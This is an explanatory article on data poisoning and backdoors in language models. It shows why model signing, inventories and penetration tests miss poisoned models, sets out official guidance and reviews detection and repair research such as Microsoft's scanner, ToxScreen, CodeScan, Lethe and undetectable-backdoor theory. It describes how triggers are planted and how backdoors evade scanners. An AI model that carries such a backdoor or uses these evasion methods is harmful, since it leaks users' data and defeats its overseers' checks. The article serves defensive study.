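| Penetration testing | Testers could not break in with the methods they tried | What the model does with a trigger that the testers never used |

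Scanning a model for malware is still worthwhile. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of the non-profit's list of security risks, warns of malware in shared model files as well as poisoning.

Code review can catch some attacks on models. NIST describes "architectural" backdoors, in which the attacker changes the model's structure, and an attack that manipulates the random choices made during training so that the model does worse on certain classes. Both require changes to the design or the training program, which a reviewer can inspect. Proving that a training program is sound is much harder. Because training is partly random, two untampered runs can produce different weights, so a reviewer can't check a model just by repeating the training and comparing the weights.

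What a penetration test can find depends on which attacks the testers include. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, has started building standard attack scenarios for AI systems, and the first ones include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Such a test might expose a model that has been poisoned to make it generally easier to hijack, as in PoisonedAlign, but it would probably miss a narrow backdoor.

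### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash H of the file W and combines it with a private key to produce a signature:

σ = Sign(private key, H(W))

A user who receives a file W′ computes its hash and runs

Verify(public key, H(W′), σ)

which succeeds only if W′ is the file that the publisher signed. If anyone has changed a single weight, verification fails. The training data D appears nowhere in the calculation. A publisher can produce a valid signature for any file at all, whether the model in it is clean or poisoned.

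Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how model signing works in practice. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and its model-signing tool has reached version 1.0. During training, the developer's system obtains a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of a person or program, signs the model, and records the signature in a log. The log makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name without anyone noticing. Sigstore also proposes that training software sign each model automatically when it saves the file. The software would then sign a poisoned model just as it signs a clean one.

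Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* states that verification confirms a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is true of the file but not necessarily of the model's behaviour. If the developers unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the file they meant to release can contain a backdoor they did not intend.

Signing does protect against a serious attack that data screening can't stop. Banerjee says someone with access to a company's deployment systems could replace a clean model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. He recommends signed records of how a model was trained, along with regular checks of the deployed weights against a reference hash. These checks would also detect an edit to a few neurons, as in Microsoft's Lazarus method, if the edit was made after the company recorded the hash. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*,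 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

### Inventories and training records

An AI bill of materials, or component inventory, covers some of what a signature leaves out. It lists everything that went into building a model and can include where each dataset came from and how it has changed, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's advice.

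Model signatures and inventories don't yet work well together. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures don't cover the provenance of training data. The inventory formats CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage but offer no cryptographic proof of it. A supplier could therefore leave a dataset off the inventory, and a customer checking the model's signature would see nothing wrong.

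The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is working on extending its model signatures to cover information about training data sources. Sharif's proposal goes further, with an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. Either would make the records harder to alter afterwards, and Sharif's chain should also expose changes to the data on its way into training. But if the dataset was poisoned before the first record, the chain would document the data's path into the model without revealing the poisoning.

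### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on a public dataset to make a customer-service agent, and someone has contributed 100 poisoned examples to that dataset. Boisvert and colleagues planted a data-leaking backdoor in their own customer-service agent with that many examples.

The company downloads the dataset and checks its hash, which matches because the maintainer computed it after the poisoned examples went in. The base model has a valid signature from a reputable publisher, and a scan finds no malware in the file. An engineer with the right permissions runs the training program. Colleagues have reviewed its code, and its libraries have no known vulnerabilities. The engineer records the dataset's name and version in the inventory, and the company signs the finished model. Penetration testers then attack the service for a week. They report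 a badly configured server but never type the trigger.

Customers receive a model that has a backdoor even though it is correctly signed, free of malware and fully documented. Every check gave an accurate result, but none examined what the model had learned from the 100 examples.

How much a passed check should reassure the company depends on how often poisoned and clean models pass it:

odds of poisoning afterwards = odds beforehand × P(pass | poisoned) / P(pass | clean)

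A model poisoned through its training data passes all of these checks about as often as a clean one. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and passing more of these checks hardly changes the odds that the model is poisoned.

Conventional controls reduce the risk more when an attacker might have tampered with something other than the training data. Suppose a reviewer believes that two models in every 1,000 are poisoned, one through its training data and one because somebody replaced the file after the publisher signed it. If the signing key is secure, a valid signature rules out the replacement and roughly halves the risk. Checking the signature again, or adding a second signature to the same file, would not reduce the remaining risk from poisoned data.

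If the dataset's maintainer later announces that someone tampered with it, the company can also use the paperwork to look up which of its models used that version and withdraw them. NIST also describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

### Controls that make poisoning harder

How much access control helps depends on where the training data comes from. Banerjee notes that most pretraining data is public, so an attacker can try to poison it without access to the company. Most of the data for later training comes from private sources, and poisoning it generally requires an insider or a compromised account. Restricting who can edit that data therefore makes poisoning harder at a stage where Pallakonda and colleagues needed comparatively few poisoned examples to plant a hidden action in an agent. Banerjee adds that an insider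 could study the company's data filters and write poison to get past them, which is a reason to restrict access to the filters as well.

Reviewing changes to data works much like reviewing changes to code. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who changes it sign the revision. A log that allows additions but no deletions should record every change, so that no single person can alter the data without leaving a trace. The developer should stop and audit the database if it fails its certificate check before a training run.

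These measures deter a dishonest employee, who must either sign the poisoned revision or steal a colleague's key. They are less effective against an outside contributor whose bad examples look normal to the person approving them. The NSA acknowledges a similar problem with public datasets, where several of its recommendations depend on curators noticing malicious edits.

For pages collected from the web, the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. But the developer would also lose legitimate material that appears in only one place.

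Banerjee suggests that a developer who uses secure storage, and so can be sure nobody has altered the data, could also run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, this could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. The check would take a lot of computation, and the developer might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

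### What official guidance recommends

NSA, OWASP and MITRE all recommend tracking where training data came from. NSA also wants companies to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that never searched for poison could honestly sign that statement, so a customer should also ask how the supplier checked for it. NSA similarly says that model developers should, ideally, provide evidence that their filters work. It does not prescribe a filtering method because research is still developing, and it calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

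OWASP recommends both conventional and AI-specific measures, including vetting data vendors, versioning datasets so that changes are visible, restricting a model's exposure to unverified sources, and red-teaming.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its 2026.07 release gives poisoned training data as an example of "persistence", meaning ways for an intruder to keep a foothold after losing access. A company recovering from a break-in may reset every password and remove all the malware, then train its next model on data that the intruder altered. The catalogue's entry on the technique, *Poison Training Data*, warns that the resulting weakness may be hard to detect.

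According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS labels the technique "realized", meaning that attacks using it have occurred outside research. NIST cites one case that ATLAS recorded, in which somebody submitted many slightly different samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform and caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. This case differs from a hidden backdoor in a finished language model because VirusTotal's system kept learning from new submissions.

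Research has since weakened some of the advice. In May 2025, NSA recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are few of them. The later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that extra clean data does little to prevent a backdoor and can even strengthen one. Adding clean data may still help against poisoning that makes a model worse overall. NSA also says that slow changes in performance probably reflect a gradual shift in the input data, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. But a backdoor may not change performance until someone uses it. OWASP recommends monitoring training loss, but in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments the loss did not show whether an attack had worked.

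In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST says that scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding poisoned models requires new approaches. It calls designing models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

NIST is still turning these concerns into detailed controls. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems, to AI. According to *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025), the proposal describes AI's risks as distinct from those of traditional software, particularly for model integrity and training data. NIST published an annotated outline of one overlay in January 2026. In October it renamed the project after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's project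 page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still describes the overlays as future work.

A second NIST project, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, is also unfinished. NIST published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025. Comments closed in January 2026 and NIST held working sessions in April and May, but its page for the profile still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

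### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by addressing poisoning in law. Article 15 of the EU AI Act says that technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that doesn't cover every chatbot or coding assistant. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the measures must suit the risks and circumstances, which leaves room for judgement.

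As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. For poisoning, those standards will have to define adequate detection, and researchers have not yet settled what that is.

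The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model, according to an analysis by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. A company may therefore be able to comply even though nobody can fully secure the model, if other parts of the system reduce the risk enough. The JRC warns that this won't always be possible.

### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

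NIST gives similar advice: treat the model as an untrusted component, and design the application so that an attacker who controls its outputs can do less harm. This approach doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor. The expected damage from one is roughly

damage per task = q × a × c

where q is the share of tasks that contain the trigger, a is the attack success rate on those tasks, and c is the average damage when the attack succeeds. A company that doesn't know about the backdoor can't measure q or a, but it can reduce c.

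Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents, for example, sent private information to an outside server. If a company's network lets its agent contact only approved servers, and the attacker's isn't one of them, the data can't leave by that route even if the trigger works every time. The blocked attempts also appear in the network log, and may be the first sign that something is wrong with the model.

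Other limits work the same way. An agent that answers questions about orders can have read-only access to the order database. A purchasing agent can have a spending cap, and a person can approve payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. Approval helps only if that person understands the request and has time to review it. OWASP lists excessive agency and poor checking of model outputs as risks alongside poisoning. A company has reason to address those two risks even if its model is clean, because prompt injections and ordinary mistakes can cause similar damage.

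Permissions offer much less protection when the harm is in the model's answer, because a model needs no special access to write a slanted summary or insecure code. A company can still review that code as if it came from an unknown contributor. Static analysis, which can't find a backdoor in the weights, can find some of the flaws that a backdoor puts into a program. Subtle flaws may get through. Banerjee imagines a poisoned coding agent that adds small errors in timing or login checks, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code.

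A company can also remove only so many permissions before an agent stops being useful. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages and send replies, but the company can let it reply only to the customer who wrote and access only that customer's records.

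## How well can a poisoned model be detected or repaired?

A company can limit a model's permissions without finding a backdoor. Researchers have also built tools to find backdoors in trained models and methods to try to remove them. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from what researchers assume the defender already has.

### What the defender has to work with

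| What the defender has | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a service only | Sending inputs and reading the answers | Customers of closed models |
| The weights | Measuring the model's internal activity | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model |
| A clean reference model | Comparing the suspect model with a normal one | Developers who kept the version from before fine-tuning |
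| The training data | Searching for the poisoned examples themselves | Whoever ran the training, if they kept the data |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Scoring every answer for one kind of harm | Anyone with a specific threat in mind |

Knowing which behaviour to look for may matter most in detecting a backdoor. In a blog post about their detection benchmark, ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without this knowledge. Language models have countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins with a request to reply in Spanish, the model replies in Spanish. A tool that flagged every behaviour of this kind would flag every model. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has no evidence to work from.

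### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signatures the team found in poisoned models. Microsoft announced the scanner in February 2026. It needs the model's weights but no training data, no clean reference model and, according to the paper, no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

One sign of a backdoor appeared in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, while the other tokens in the prompt drew very little on them. The output also became more predictable when the trigger was present, especially if the backdoor produced a fixed sentence.

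Poisoned models also leaked training data. The team gave each model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it generate text from there. The outputs often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

The last signature is that an inexact version of the trigger can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models and the poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues tested were less responsive to inexact triggers.

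The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model and picks out strings that keep recurring. It cuts these into short sequences and gives each sequence x a score:

L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

The first term is low when there is little attention from the prompt to x, the second when x makes the output predictable, and the third when x makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The scanner then adds the ten lowest-scoring sequences to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough. Searching only leaked text keeps the amount of computation practical.

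The team tested 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the five hostile-sentence models it missed, the trigger either did not appear in the leaked text or did not make the final ten.

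The paper reports no false positives among the 13 clean models in the hostile-sentence test. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for a test without failures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models. BAIT, which looks for a fixed planted response, detected 77% of the poisoned Llama models, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan detected 42%, even though the team had given it the exact planted behaviour.

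The new scanner still assumes something about the behaviour. Its last step needs a way to measure change, and the team used one measure for repeated sentences and another for flaws in code. They also set γ and δ differently for the two tests. A backdoor that slanted a model's summaries would need a third measure, which someone would have to devise. The results therefore weaken but do not refute the claim that a defender must know which behaviour to look for.

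The test models also suited the method. Half of the examples in the team's training sets were poisoned, all with the same trigger, which probably made the poison easy to memorise. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and should be only one part of a company's defences. According to the paper, an attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

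### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger based on a topic or an attitude has no fixed wording to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. The experiment used simpler sampling than Microsoft's and didn't run the rest of the scanner, but the later steps can't find a trigger that isn't in the leaked text.

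Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the planted action, which they assumed the defender knew, and searched the model's internal activity for the idea that triggered it. This worked in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test set of about 800 poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion weights each. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, turning negative in tone, and disparaging one famous person. The triggers included single words, phrases, a topic and a style of slang. In these tests, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

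Three of the methods tested use the model's gradients to build an input that produces the feared behaviour. None of them recovered a planted trigger. The inputs they found that produced the behaviour were ordinary jailbreaks, which also exist for clean models and so don't show that anyone poisoned the model.

A simple look-up did better. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

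The team had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and tried every candidate at the prompt position where the trigger had appeared in training. For a one-token trigger, a real defender could come close to this by testing the whole vocabulary at several positions. The list above already requires about 3.6 million answers per model. For a two-token trigger, the same 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs, and for a phrase the defender would have to guess the wording. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once it is on the list, but it didn't test whether a defender could get it there. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective".

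Some of the first-place rankings are also weak evidence that the trigger can be detected. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger ranked first without standing out. In the same model's refusal test, the trigger ranked 345th. Many of the poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which hides the trigger. But Hughes and colleagues point out that this vulnerability is itself a warning sign, and a developer who saw it would probably not release the model.

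To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how tightly refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let σ(x) be the strength of that dependence on the input x. For a candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = σ(x with c added) / σ(x)

Planted triggers usually lowered this ratio more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The paper's method description gives a stricter cut-off, 0.70, so the separation needs checking on models that weren't used to choose the cut-off. In the blog post, which covers fewer models, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered 42% of triggers, compared with 0% for two of the gradient searches.

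The poisoning also changed scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These scores differed by up to 10 points from those of a clean model, fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, while average accuracy over four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's. TruthfulQA scores fell in models with a refusal backdoor and rose in models with a backdoor for negative tone or for disparaging one person. The defender in this study isn't supposed to have a clean model to compare against, and without one, a TruthfulQA score that is a few points high or low wouldn't look suspicious.

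Removing such side effects may have drawbacks for the attacker. When the team trained models to behave like the original on clean inputs, refusal backdoors mostly failed, and their average attack success rate fell from 39% to 9%. Backdoors for negative tone remained more effective, with a success rate of about 68%, except in the 8-billion-weight models, which lost much of their general ability.

### Scanning models that write code

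A defender who knows exactly which behaviour they fear may be able to check a model for it without access to the weights. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, which checks code-writing models for particular types of security flaw. The defender supplies a list of flaws and, for each one, 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code.

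CodeScan tries each candidate token separately, adding it to the unfinished code and letting the model complete it. If the token begins the attacker's insecure code, a poisoned model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan then compares the structure of the completions, ignoring details such as variable names. If one structure recurs, a separate language model checks it for the flaw. Because CodeScan looks for the insecure code instead of the trigger, it also works on poisoned models that have no trigger.

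The CodeScan tests covered 117 models and three types of flaw. In the main set of models, with about 7 billion weights each, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned ones, but in three of them the code it recovered was not what the attacker had planted. Its average F1 score was about 0.98. It wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models, or 7.4%. BAIT wrongly flagged 70%, because ordinary code is repetitive enough to look like a fixed planted response. CodeScan took about an hour per run on average.

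These are the strongest detection results here, but they apply only to flaws on the defender's list. A longer list would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. If the check for each type of flaw had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, a clean model checked for ten types would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Questioning the model

Auditors can also question a model about its views. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models poisoned with Phantom Transfer, an attack that had survived all their data-level defences. Petri, which uses one language model to question another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, worked much better on models with an unconditional preference for Ronald Reagan. A judge model flagged 100% of those tests as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of tests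 on a clean model.

Results were much worse on backdoored models, where the preference depended on a trigger. Having the model complete sentences about its loyalties gave mixed results when the preference was unconditional and also did much worse on the backdoored models.

### What an alarm means

False positives matter so much because most models are presumably clean. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner detects 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

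- 100 are poisoned, and the scanner flags 95 of them;
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 4,995 of them.

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

so about 98% of alarms are false. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a company has good reason to suspect one model in ten, perhaps because they all come from a compromised supplier, 68% of the alarms are real.

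Only five of the 94,910 models that pass are poisoned, or about one in 19,000, so a pass is better evidence that a model is clean than it may seem. But this holds only for the kinds of backdoor on which the researchers measured the 95% figure. A pass from a scanner that finds fixed phrases is weak evidence against a backdoor triggered by a topic.

In this example, the judge that flagged 30% of tests on a clean model would do much worse than the scanner. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, only about one in 300 of the judge's alarms would be real, even if it caught every poisoned model. Microsoft's scanner might do far better, but 13 clean models are too few to show that. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm.

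If a scanner recovers a trigger, the defender can check the alarm by testing that trigger on the model. A string that makes the model answer unrelated questions with the same hostile sentence is far stronger evidence of a backdoor than a high score from the scanner. The test is less conclusive for a backdoor that removes refusals, because a jailbreak has the same effect on a clean model.

### Repair

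A defender could also skip detection and repair every model. Nearly all of them would be clean, so the repair must not damage them.

The simplest repair is to train the model further on clean examples. This sometimes works, but safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* study. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, go beyond further training. They assume that a customer has sent data to an outside firm for fine-tuning, received a poisoned model, and kept the original data. The customer trains a second, clean model on less than 10% of that data and merges the two. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average:

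θ_merged = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_poisoned

where t, between 0 and 1, is the clean model's share. Lethe uses a variant that follows an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

The table compares Lethe with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2, which had to judge whether film reviews are positive. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by clean performance in brackets.

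| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA (several trigger words needed together) | 100% (91%) | 100% (94%) | 6.6% (94%) |
| BadEdit (edited weights) | 100% (72%) | 4.6% (89%) | 1.6% (82%) |
| ROME (edited weights) | 100% (68%) | 5.2% (91%) | 0% (75%) |
| MEMIT (edited weights) | 100% (70%) | 0% (90%) | 1.3% (71%) |
| LWP (altered early layers) | 74% (87%) | 3.4% (91%) | 4.9% (91%) |

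Fine-tuning did about as well as Lethe against four of the attacks and left the models at least as accurate. It had no effect on CBA, the one attack in the table that works mainly through poisoned training examples, while Lethe reduced its success rate to 6.6%. Lethe's advantage is therefore that it works against more kinds of attack. In the main classification tests, which covered three models, Lethe kept attack success rates below 7%. Against a chat backdoor with a trigger spread over several turns, the success rate was still 8% to 16%.

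Lethe requires clean data. A customer who outsourced the training would have it, but a company that downloaded a finished model might not. Chen and colleagues report, however, that synthetic data worked about as well.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) repair a suspect model by training it on clean data plus some extra material, then making it unlearn the extra material. They report that this also removes the original backdoor, leaving an attack success rate of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%. They present the effect as an observation, so it's hard to predict when the method might fail.

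BackFlush also detects backdoors, using the finding that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. It compares the suspect model's loss on a new, artificial backdoor with a clean model's loss on the same backdoor. This step requires a clean model, although the paper criticises other defences for relying on clean models and describes its own method as free of prior knowledge.

Some model owners deliberately plant a secret phrase and response as a watermark to prove ownership, which complicates any repair. The watermark works like a backdoor, and ordinary unlearning destroyed it along with the harmful backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues therefore developed a gentler form of unlearning that left the watermark intact.

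### Why a lower success rate doesn't prove removal

A partial repair can leave some of the trigger's weight in place. Suppose that in the small classifier from earlier, the trigger's weight v is 10 in the poisoned model and 0 in the clean one. If the customer merges the two with t = 0.7, the merged model has v = 3.

| Input | Score from ordinary features | Probability of the attacker's label, no trigger | With trigger |
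|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | −4 | 2% | 27% |
| Borderline case | −2 | 12% | 73% |

The trigger no longer changes the model's decision on clear cases, but it would still flip borderline ones. A test set of only clear cases would therefore show an attack success rate of 0%, even though an attacker who can choose the input could use a borderline case.

Researchers can measure attack success rates like those for Lethe only because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. A company repairing a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't run the same test. Lethe also adds definitions, so a low rate for the whole method doesn't show that the merged weights alone are safe.

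Even if a model rarely shows the backdoor behavior when tested with the right trigger, that result may not last. In one replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a suppressed backdoor came back after further training.

Removing the part of a model that best recognises a backdoor's trigger may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress it.

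Cutting away parts of the network is a cruder approach. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (the units that compute attention), the success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that made the tone negative, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%. By then the models did no better than chance on MMLU, so the judge may have been rating broken text as negative.

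### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may fix some of these weaknesses, but cryptography sets a limit on what any detector can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

| P(A flags the backdoored model) − P(A flags the clean model) |

is too small to matter. The test then raises alarms equally often for both, so an alarm says nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

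"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, one of which is that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The backdoor works only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. Nobody can forge a signature without the attacker's secret key, so no feasible amount of testing will set off the backdoor. Somebody who could inspect the model's workings might still notice the signature check.

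The other result applies even when the tester can see all the weights, but only for certain simple networks built on randomly drawn numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution, then trains the network honestly on the customer's data. Telling the altered distribution from the original would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The guarantee depends on that belief being correct.

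In both cases the attacker controls how the model is built, so neither result carries over directly to data poisoning. Someone who only contributes examples can't choose the network's random numbers or add a signature check. They depend on the developer's training program to learn the backdoor, and backdoors learned that way have often been imprecise. Microsoft's scanner relies on this imprecision, whereas a signature check would reject a partial trigger. The theory is more relevant to a company that downloads a model from a publisher it doesn't trust. Although it rules out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, one that catches the backdoors attackers actually plant may still be possible.

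An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to neutralise backdoors without finding them, provided that the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. The simplest case is a task in which the correct answer f is a linear function. For any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

When an input x may contain a trigger, the defender gives the suspect model x + r and r separately, then subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is random enough, neither input carries the trigger. If the model is wrong on a share ε of such random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2ε of the time, and repeating the calculation with other values of r reduces the error further.

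The guarantee depends on the task, not the model, so an attacker can't design a backdoor that evades it. Lethe and BackFlush also work without knowledge of the trigger, but neither has a comparable proof. This guarantee covers only tasks with the right structure, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows how to hide a question to a chatbot inside random-looking ones and then work out the correct answer from the replies.
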